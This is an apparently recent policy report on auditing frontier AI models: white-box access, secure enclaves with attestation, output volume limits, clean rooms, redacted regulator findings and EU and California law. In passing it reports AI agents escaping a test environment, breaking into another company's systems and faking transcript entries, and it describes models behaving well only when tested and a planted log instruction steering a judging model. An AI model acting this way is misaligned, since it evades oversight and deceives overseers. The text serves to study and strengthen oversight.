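*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that a rigorous audit requires more than questioning a model and reading its answers. An examiner can try only a limited number of questions, and her choice of questions reflects what she already suspects. She may also misidentify the cause of the model's behaviour if she has only its answers to work from.

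Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) adds another reason for white-box access, warning that models can increasingly tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass a black-box examination. The problem is real, although Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from deeper access.

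The best evidence on how much deeper access helps comes from Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how many of the model's layers the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Deeper access hardly helped. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between the model's average answers for each group, so an auditor mainly needs more answers.

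The second task was to catch a company that reports the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. An auditor that saw only the answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better as it saw more of the model, because the activations that led to an answer would be harder to fake than the answer itself, which a company can easily swap.

In the third task, auditors tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. Goyal and colleagues scored each auditor by its AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply.

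- With 3,000 example conversations and no view of the internal layers, the AUC averaged 0.90.
- With only 100 conversations and a view of one layer, it was 0.92.
- With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it was 0.98.

Access to activations from more than one layer barely improved lie detection. A company could therefore provide most of what a lie detector needs by sharing one layer's activations, without releasing the weights.

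The detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Even with full access, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie more access made them worse. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a better auditing method might achieve more with the same access. Their tasks had fixed questions, whereas an examiner often doesn't know what she is looking for. They cite an earlier exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

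### What a company risks

RUSI's report tries to set out which kinds of access create which risks. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted individual experts, 39 people in all, including staff of frontier AI companies. Experts reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project. The resulting matrix rates each combination of access and risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" that it makes the attack easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

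| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

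Letting outsiders question a model carries a risk of theft, because someone could train an imitation on its answers, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, so an examiner who only needs to read activations should not also be allowed to alter the weights.

The ratings are the judgement of a group of experts. The report calls them indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix also doesn't show how much risk an examiner adds beyond that from people who already have access. The report rates the risk of getting past safeguards as high for anyone who can ask the model questions, but millions of customers can do that once a company has released the model, so a few vetted examiners add little risk. The rating matters more before release, or when the company gives examiners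 a version without safeguards.

The report covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, not regulators or the police, who may have legal powers that private evaluators lack.

### Hardware that proves what it runs

A company may want to protect its model's weights, and an examiner may want to protect her test questions, because a company that has seen them could train its model to pass. A secure enclave, a section of a computer that the computer's owner cannot look into, can protect both. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how it works.

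The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with it, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data if it inspects the memory.

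The examiner also needs to know which program is running, since a program could send her questions to the company. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The enclave then produces a signed report of these fingerprints, in a process called attestation. The examiner checks the signature, checks that the report includes a random number she has just sent (so that nobody can reuse an old report), and compares the fingerprints with those of the software she agreed to. She sends her questions only after these checks succeed. The company makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

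A fingerprint is useful only if the examiner knows which program it belongs to. Ideally the software is public and rebuilding it always produces the same fingerprint, so one honest person can expose a substituted program. But the code that runs a frontier model is often a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest that the company could hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved mathematical operations, none of which can send data anywhere.

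Attestation can also help show which model an examiner tested. In the design from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave takes a fingerprint of the model's weights and signs it. A company could still pass the test with one model and sell another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public register, so that users can verify that they are using the model that passed.

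An enclave still requires some trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break its guarantees, but a leaked chip secret or a software flaw could also break them. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that the technology adds a significant layer of defence but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. A company would be unwise to rely on it alone to protect valuable weights.

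### Testing Gemini without seeing it

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran the first trial, an evaluation in an enclave using GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. The run took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial showed that a government body and a company could each approve or refuse every computation.

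*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial with real secrets, using Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or the answers.

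The technical paper by Trask and colleagues describes three gaps. Google would have had to rewrite too much of its code to use only approved operations, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some code would run that the evaluators could not inspect. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, on Google's own cloud. The guarantee assumes that the cloud company has no reason to work against the user, but Google was also the company under examination, so AVERI had to trust it more than the design intends.

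The trial used one graphics chip and a small model. Larger models need many chips working together, and the researchers have not yet extended the system to them. They found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power.

The evaluation was also black-box. AVERI sent questions and judged the answers, which it could have done through an ordinary connection if it had been willing to show Google the questions. Hiding the answers from Google is reasonable with black-box access but would be dangerous with deeper access, because a company that can't read what an examiner takes out can't check it for pieces of the weights.

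### Signals without the weights

A 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, would give outside examiners deeper access to a model so that they can look for faults that black-box tests cannot reliably find, such as concealed abilities or hazardous knowledge that the developer has not fully removed. The model runs in an enclave. Examiners use a standard interface that gives them signals from inside the model but never the raw weights, and anything they want to take away goes through a controlled egress channel. The proposal offers three ways to set up the facility, each dividing trust differently, so that a company can choose one it finds acceptable.

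Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has set out a design of this kind in a white paper. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe what its interface would let an examiner do:

- copy the activations while the model answers a question
- alter the activations to see how the answer changes
- see which specialised parts of the model handle a question, in models that have such parts
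- measure which words in a question most affect the answer

Pour Demain tried some of this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight graphics chips in protected mode and a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, the company whose platform ran the test, report that protected mode made the work 33 to 38 percent slower. In normal use, it slows GLM-5.1 by only about 7 percent. Encryption mainly slows traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, and the tool turns off a shortcut that normally keeps this traffic low.

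These percentages exclude the slowdown that the tool itself causes. In one set of timings in the post, a task takes 0.445 seconds in normal use, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and protection. With both, the task takes almost five times as long as in normal use, mostly because of the tool. An examiner with a few days of access would notice the delay, although the post suggests that a redesigned tool could reduce it.

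The prototype shows that examiners can look inside a large model while it runs in protected hardware, but not that the controls would stop a determined thief. According to the 2026 proposal, the protected hardware is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap between possible and existing secure facilities across the whole field.

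### A megabyte a day

The proposal's abstract says that the egress channel "bounds extraction risk" but gives no figure. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which together fill a terabyte, or a million megabytes. An examiner limited to taking out one megabyte a day would need a million days, about 2,700 years, to remove the whole model.

The table compares this with a page of plain text, which takes up about 3,000 bytes.

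| Daily limit | Time to take out the weights | Pages of text per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years | About 330,000 |
| 1 megabyte | 2,700 years | About 330 |
| 1 kilobyte | 2.7 million years | A third of a page |

The limit has to cover all examiners together, because they could pool what they take. Ten examiners each taking a megabyte a day would need 270 years to copy the weights, or about 140 if they compressed each weight to half a byte. The company would have replaced the model long before then.

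A volume limit also protects against indirect theft of the weights. An examiner who sees a layer's inputs and outputs could write equations for the layer's weights, much as the census researchers wrote equations from published tables. But a full solution would be as large as the weights, so the limit would stop her from taking it out. The company can enforce the limit without reading her files, because it can count a file's bytes even when the file is encrypted. The US research centers' cap on the number of estimates is a cruder version of this limit.

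The limit would force examiners to do their analysis inside the enclave. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each producing 8,000 two-byte numbers for every word it processes. The activations for a single word then fill 1.28 megabytes, more than the day's allowance. The examiner would have to run her lie detector inside and take out only its scores, just as an economist takes out regression results and leaves the records behind.

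Other secrets are far smaller than the weights. The company may not want competitors to know how many layers its model has, a number that fits in a few characters. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file can be sensitive. Someone might also train a useful imitation of the model on much less than a terabyte of its answers.

Hazardous details are the hardest to contain. If the model produces a working recipe for a pathogen, the recipe may fit on one page. An examiner limited to a megabyte a day could take out more than 300 such pages in one day. A limit of a kilobyte a day would delay one page by only three days, and it would make a useful report almost impossible to write.

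Someone who understands the subject has to read everything that leaves the facility. A chemist might recognise a harmless-looking temperature as the missing step in a synthesis, while a checker trained to count cells in tables would let it through. The need for expert reading suggests a much lower limit on output than protecting the weights requires. At two minutes a page, one reader would need 11 hours for 330 pages. A facility with a single expert reader should set its limit by how much that person can read carefully, which will also keep the weights safe.

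### A guarded room

A company could also protect its model with physical security. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest that examiners work in the kind of secure room that intelligence agencies use. Examiners would hand in their phones at the door and have full access to the model inside, but could not take drives or paper in or out. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with no ports, on which the examiner can read the screen and type but cannot copy files.

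Two leaks prompted the work of Volkov and colleagues. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online a week after Meta announced it and began sharing it with researchers, and in January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked. According to the reports they cite, the leaker was an employee of one of the companies Mistral had shared the model with. Neither leak came from an audit, but both happened after a company sent out copies. UK Biobank's volunteer data also leaked after it sent out copies.

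A guarded room lets examiners follow up unexpected results, which is harder when both sides must approve every piece of code in advance. It also needs no new technology. But it is inconvenient, and Volkov and colleagues leave its cost for later work. Although nobody can memorise a terabyte of data, a specialist could remember a page of hazardous details, so protecting those details depends on whether the people in the room can be trusted.

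Companies already use similar arrangements for business secrets. A clean room is a controlled place where outsiders can analyse confidential material, and a clean team is a small group who may see it on behalf of colleagues who may not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI auditors adopt such methods. For example, a few members of an audit team might read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes clean rooms among the options for a company's own auditors, along with access that expires or has a rate limit.

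Even when outside researchers work in a developer's secure offices, the terms of the visit can limit what they learn, as happened at OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact their report.

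### A language model as the examiner

The opposite approach is to let nobody in. The company and the examiner agree on a question, such as whether the company trained its model on a certain kind of data. A language model that both sides trust runs in an enclave, reads the company's confidential logs, and returns only "yes" or "no". Attestation shows both sides that the agreed model and instructions ran. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly.

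A volume limit protects hazardous details only when each output is a yes-or-no answer. Such an answer carries one bit, and a page of text contains about 24,000 bits. If someone rigged the system to smuggle out a one-page recipe, it would take about 460 years at one answer a week.

This protection means the examiner learns very little. She can't ask why the answer was "yes" or notice something odd in the logs. The language model may also be wrong. A dishonest company could plant an instruction in its logs to answer "no", and if the model is public, the company can test different wordings on its own copy until one works. If the model is secret, one side has to trust it without being able to test it.

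A language model therefore suits routine checks that both sides already understand. People have to work out which questions are worth asking, and they need a room or an enclave where they can explore. An examiner might spend a few weeks inside, turn what she learns into a dozen automatic checks, and return periodically to see whether they still cover the right things.

### Do the Five Safes fit?

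RUSI's report lists security controls by the threat they address. Most of them fit under the Five Safes, but the last two headings need new methods.

| | Research records | Frontier model | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Reviewed proposal | Access limited to an agreed evaluation | Well, if examiners can follow up surprises |
| People | Training and accreditation | Security screening, training and contracts | Well |
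| Settings | Isolated computers and logs | Enclave with no exports, session logs, logins that expire | Well for people, less well for the model |
| Data | Remove names | Reveal activations but not weights | Partly |
| Outputs | Minimum counts and dominance tests | Volume limit and an expert reader | Poorly |

The settings have to contain the model as well as the examiner. Unlike a patient's record, a model can take actions, and OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tampered with its own weights or surroundings, because the fingerprints would no longer match. Nobody has shown this with a highly capable model, and it would not stop a model from putting something harmful in an answer that the examiner was allowed to take away.

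A company can't make a model "safe data" by removing its hazardous knowledge, the way a custodian removes names from records, because the examiner is there to find out whether the model has that knowledge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to give evaluators versions of the model without safeguards where appropriate. The company can still keep the weights hidden behind an interface, which is closer to OpenSAFELY's approach than to removing names.

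Output checking changes the most. A threshold rule doesn't work for a finding about a single model, so the facility limits the volume of output to protect the weights. To check for hazardous details, it needs reviewers with expertise in biology, chemistry or computer security, who have no equivalent of the p% rule for judging when a description is specific enough to help an attacker.

A statistical office, as custodian of its data, seldom has much to lose if an economist finds that a factory closure hurt local firms. An AI company is both the custodian of the model and the subject of the examination. If it also controls what results leave the research environment, it could block an embarrassing finding and say it was protecting a secret.

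## Could a regulator act on findings that leave out the hazardous details?

A regulator probably could. To order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, the regulator needs to know which model failed a test and by how much, but not the hazardous instructions the model wrote. The harder problem is that a company may remove embarrassing facts along with the dangerous ones.

### A hypothetical case

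The following case is invented. On 2 March a company publishes a safety report for a model called Alder 4, stating that no test found that the model gave serious help with biological weapons. In April an employee tells the regulator that this is false. She writes that a test on 3 February did find such help, that the results are in a document called "Bio planning results, second draft", and that managers decided on 11 February to leave them out of the report.

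She sends no files, because copying them could expose her to a lawsuit and would put hazardous details in another inbox. The regulator can instead use the dates and the title to demand the specific document from the company. The company would struggle to deny that the document exists, since calendars, drafts and records of computing jobs would point to the test.

The regulator first orders the company to preserve these records and a working copy of the model, so that investigators can question the model. The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in came mainly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

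Two examiners then go to the company's offices. They read that Alder 4, with its safeguards off, completed 62 of 200 planning tasks, or 31 percent. In its published policy, the company promises that if a result exceeds 20 percent, it will report the result and add protections. The examiners rerun the test on the same version, and it completes 58 tasks, or 29 percent. They write up their findings, and a checker who knows biology reads the draft before it leaves the offices.

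### What an order needs

The checker releases the facts in the table. The prompts, the model's answers and the names of any pathogens stay inside.

| Fact released | In this case | What the regulator needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Alder 4, with a fingerprint of its weights | To make the order cover the right model |
| Type of test | 200 planning tasks on biological weapons, safeguards off | To show that the company's policy applies |
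| Result and limit | 29 percent, against a limit of 20 | To show how far the model exceeded the limit |
| Confidence | True rate probably between 23 and 35 percent | To rule out chance |
| What the company knew | 31 percent on 3 February, left out on 2 March | To show that the report was misleading |
| Result with safeguards on | A second success rate | To choose a remedy |
| What the checker removed | Prompts, answers and pathogen names, as hazardous | To let others challenge the removal |

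The number of tasks matters as much as the percentage. If the examiners had run only 20 tasks and the model had completed six, the measured rate would be 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 52 percent. That range includes the limit, so the company could fairly argue that the model had not exceeded it.

The regulator's two complaints need different evidence. To show that the company misled the public, it needs the February result, the policy, the decision to omit the result and the March report. None of these contains hazardous details, and this complaint could succeed even if the rerun had come out below the limit. To show that the model is dangerous now, the regulator needs the rerun.

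The result with safeguards on helps the regulator choose a remedy. If the version customers use completes four of the 200 tasks, the regulator might order a corrected report and better protection for the weights. If it completes 50, the regulator has good grounds to suspend sales.

A finding also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat it as out of date once those assumptions no longer hold. If the company retrains Alder 4 in May, the April result no longer describes the model customers are using, and the examiners should test the new version.

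Publishing even these facts at once carries some risk, because anyone who reads that the model does well without its safeguards has a reason to steal it or look for a way around the safeguards. The regulator could act on the finding first and publish it after the company has fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

### A verdict on its own

Suppose the checker released only one sentence, "Alder 4 exceeded the limit." Like the sign-and-significance results that US research centers release quickly, this leaves out the size of the result. The regulator could use it to open an investigation, and perhaps to justify a short pause. But the regulator would not know whether the model completed 21 percent of the tasks or 90 percent, so it could not show that a longer ban was proportionate. The company would not know what to dispute, and a judge would have nothing to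 review.

A short answer can also leave out how the company arrived at it. In a 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on a staff survey in which none of 16 people believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points to details that Anthropic gave elsewhere. Three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but was unsure how much this mattered. A regulator who saw only "0 of 16" would not have known to ask about the changed answers.

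### Findings based on evidence the public cannot see

METR's reviews are the closest precedents for a finding released without the evidence behind it, though METR is not a regulator and Anthropic invited it in. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received unredacted copies of a risk report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, got written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report followed a similar pattern. Sabotage here means actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

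Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's reasons were right, whether the removals fairly balanced secrecy against the public interest, and whether any of the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought the public-safety label should have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though part of one could be published with little downside. METR said the missing text had little influence on its own conclusions.

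A statement like that is useful even to a reader who doesn't know what the passages contain, because she learns why Anthropic removed them and that someone outside the company thinks the argument stands without them.

Readers get much less evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that some removals were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its absence more serious because another expert might have read it differently.

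METR still published a conclusion that Anthropic had reason to dislike. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This would be a good reason for a regulator to investigate but a poor basis for a penalty, because "plausible" is a weak standard and most of the evidence is missing.

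### Tight redaction, for and against

After the November assessment, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and science committee, wanted to see the full report and asked Anthropic for it on 27 November. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that the information removed from the report was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the removals made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

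Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that it could still give the committee a confidential copy. He also wrote that White's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for the report by 11 December.

Developers' case for withholding details rests on more than commercial self-interest. If an assessment describes how a company sped up its research, publishing it could help less careful rivals do the same. Investigators also have a practical reason for restraint, because while access is voluntary, a company that dislikes one report can refuse the next visit. In METR's footnotes on the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgement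 calls about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

This argument is much weaker if a regulator can compel access, because the company can then no longer keep the regulator out by withholding an invitation. The fear of helping rivals also doesn't justify keeping material from people who are bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues recommend redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Byrne's argument is persuasive for the same reason, although a committee could leak a copy. Neither letter suggests it, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the report only in a secure room, much as economists read tax records.

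### Redaction and veto

An examiner can mark the gap if a company removes a passage, but if the company blocks the whole report, outsiders may never learn that an examination took place. Anthropic had a general veto over publication of the March sabotage review, but it let METR tell people throughout that the review was under way, so readers would have noticed if no report had appeared. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

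The terms of external reviews varied widely in 2026. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw partway through, but they received the draft a week before publication for notice rather than approval. Anthropic again held a veto over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but did not use it.

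| Work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR told readers about removals |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Withdraw, redact or anonymise | Mentioned them only if METR judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Sabotage review, March | Veto or redact | One minor point reworded, with no effect on major conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact non-public information | Important removals marked in the text |
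| Misalignment review, October | Veto or redact | None, and no conclusions changed |
| Research speed assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

In the August investigation, OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' written reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in special brackets to distinguish them from quotations. A checker could do the same with hazardous text, as long as someone who has read the original confirms that the paraphrase is fair.

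### When the examiner holds the secret

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks. In this case, the government held the more dangerous information. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 safety document for the Claude 4 models that the agency shared only high-level metrics and guidance with it, to protect sensitive nuclear information, and that Anthropic did not publish the results.

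Anthropic could still act on what it received. In August 2025 it announced that it and the agency had built a classifier, a program that sorted harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. A willing company can therefore improve a safeguard without learning the testers' secrets. The case is a weaker precedent for enforcement, because the agency was not trying to penalise Anthropic and Anthropic had no reason to dispute the results. The public cannot judge how well the models did.

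### What European and Californian law allows

The European Commission can test a model under current EU law, whereas California mostly relies on what companies report. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if those documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole EU market. It may appoint independent experts and request access through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

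These articles do not mention entering a company's premises. The examiners in the Alder case could rerun the test under Article 92, but they would need the company's consent or some other legal power to read documents at its offices. The Commission could instead demand the documents by title, and it can fine a company that supplies incomplete or misleading ones.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not give the state the right to test models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues note that the Act defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation, and that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a report. The missing Alder test would probably not count either, because it was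 an evaluation and nobody was hurt.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban would cover the complaint about the March report. The state attorney general could use general investigative powers to demand documents, then sue.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The Commission can demand them | Companies file set reports, and the attorney general has separate general powers |
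| Testing the model | Yes | No |
| Remedy | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation |
| Confidentiality | Officials and experts must protect trade secrets and source code | Companies may redact, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests |

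SB 53 also requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the original for five years. A later investigator should therefore find the full text.

Both systems protect some whistleblowers. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects workers who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report, whether they go to their employer or straight to an authority. Protection for going to the press has stricter conditions. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel.

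The employee in the Alder case would be covered in California if she worked on safety testing. If she was an engineer on another team who happened to see the document, she would have to rely on the state's more general protections. She might also lack protection if she worked in San Francisco and took her report to regulators in Brussels, because SB 53 does not list foreign regulators and the European rules mainly protect people whose work falls under a member state's law.

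### Naming one company

The finding about Alder 4 describes one company and one model, so it would fail both the threshold rule and the purpose rule at a US research center. A regulator that copied those rules exactly could publish the average risk of ten models but could not stop the most dangerous one. Its checker should instead check whether a sentence would help someone build a weapon or copy the model.

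Differencing remains a danger. Suppose the first finding is that Alder 4 completed 58 of 200 tasks. The company appeals, and a later document shows that the model completed 12 of 154 once the examiners excluded tasks about one named technique. Anyone can subtract and learn that it completed all 46 tasks on that technique. Each document looks harmless alone, but an attacker can combine them to learn what the model is best at. The checker therefore has to read appeals, court filings and press releases alongside the original finding.

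### Who should check, and who hears an appeal?

The company should not make the final decision on what leaves the research environment, because it holds the data and is also the party accused. But it knows its trade secrets better than anyone, so the checker should hear its objections. One workable arrangement would divide the decisions by the kind of detail.

| Detail | Example | Who decides on release | Who sees it anyway |
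|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | The model's answers | An expert checker who works for neither side | Examiners and, if needed, a judge |
| Trade secret | The model's training method | The regulator, after hearing the company | Examiners and the regulator |
| Embarrassing | The decision of 11 February | Nobody may remove it | Everyone |

Outside examiners also have conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and that people who move between AI companies and auditors have a waiting period. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their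 accreditation. A checker needs the same safeguards, because a biologist who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to remove too much from the findings.

Companies need assurance that examiners will keep what they learn confidential. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own staff. At the strictest level, only researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A regulator that wants companies to trust its examiners would need rules at least this strict, with penalties for breaking them.

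Examiners should be able to appeal when a checker refuses to release a sentence. The checker could first offer vaguer wording, much as a statistical checker asks a researcher to merge two groups. If the examiner thinks the new wording omits something an order needs, a small panel that includes a second expert could decide within a week, using METR's four considerations from the March review. Hazardous text should stay inside until the panel decides. If the text contains commercial secrets, the regulator should get it at once and only publication should wait, because a company could otherwise delay an urgent order by objecting to every line.

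The regulator should also publish how many sentences checkers refuse and how many of those refusals the panel overturns. Output checking services for statistics have not published equivalent figures.

### Contesting evidence that stays in the room

The company has a right to answer the accusation, and is better placed to do so than most defendants because it already has the model and its own test results. It can rerun the test and bring its own experts. It may not know the employee's name, which the regulator should protect, or any private questions the examiners added.

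The company might have a good defence for leaving out the February test, such as that the test was faulty. This happens with real tests too. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than the published score. METR became slightly less worried about the ability being tested but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in other experiments. In the Alder case, the company could show the fault to the examiners, who could then repeat the test without it.

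METR's exchange with Anthropic over the sabotage report shows how a company can correct errors without rewriting the conclusion. METR asked more than two dozen questions and shared a draft. Anthropic revised its report, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. It listed each one so readers could see what had changed. For its review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both the original and the updated version. A regulator could do the same with its draft findings.

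The company could also challenge the records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained entries that the AI agents had faked. The faking was small in scale and looked like trials of the technique. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the material. A defence lawyer would stress both facts. In the Alder case, where one test result decides the matter, people rather than AI agents should read the important documents and grade the answers.

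The regulator has the opposite worry, that the company has handed over a misleading selection. METR began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword search. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of 1,196. METR then took 100 random messages the agents had sent and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Alder 4's examiners could pick random computing jobs from the company's logs and check whether the company had disclosed the tests behind them.

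European law gives companies some procedural protection. Before the Commission decides against a company, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can move faster in an emergency. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU courts, which can cancel or change a fine. The AI Act does not specify how judges should handle a test whose answers are too dangerous to put in a court file.

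US criminal courts have handled a similar problem since 1980 under the Classified Information Procedures Act. After reading a secret document, a judge can let prosecutors replace it with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. In the Alder case, a judge could visit the secure room with a court-appointed expert, watch the examiners rerun a sample of tasks, and see the graders' marks. The company's lawyers and scientists could attend and question the graders. The judgment could then give the success rate and the reasons for believing it without revealing the answers. If the dispute were about whether one particular recipe would work, the judge would have to settle that part in private, and the public would have to trust the court's finding.
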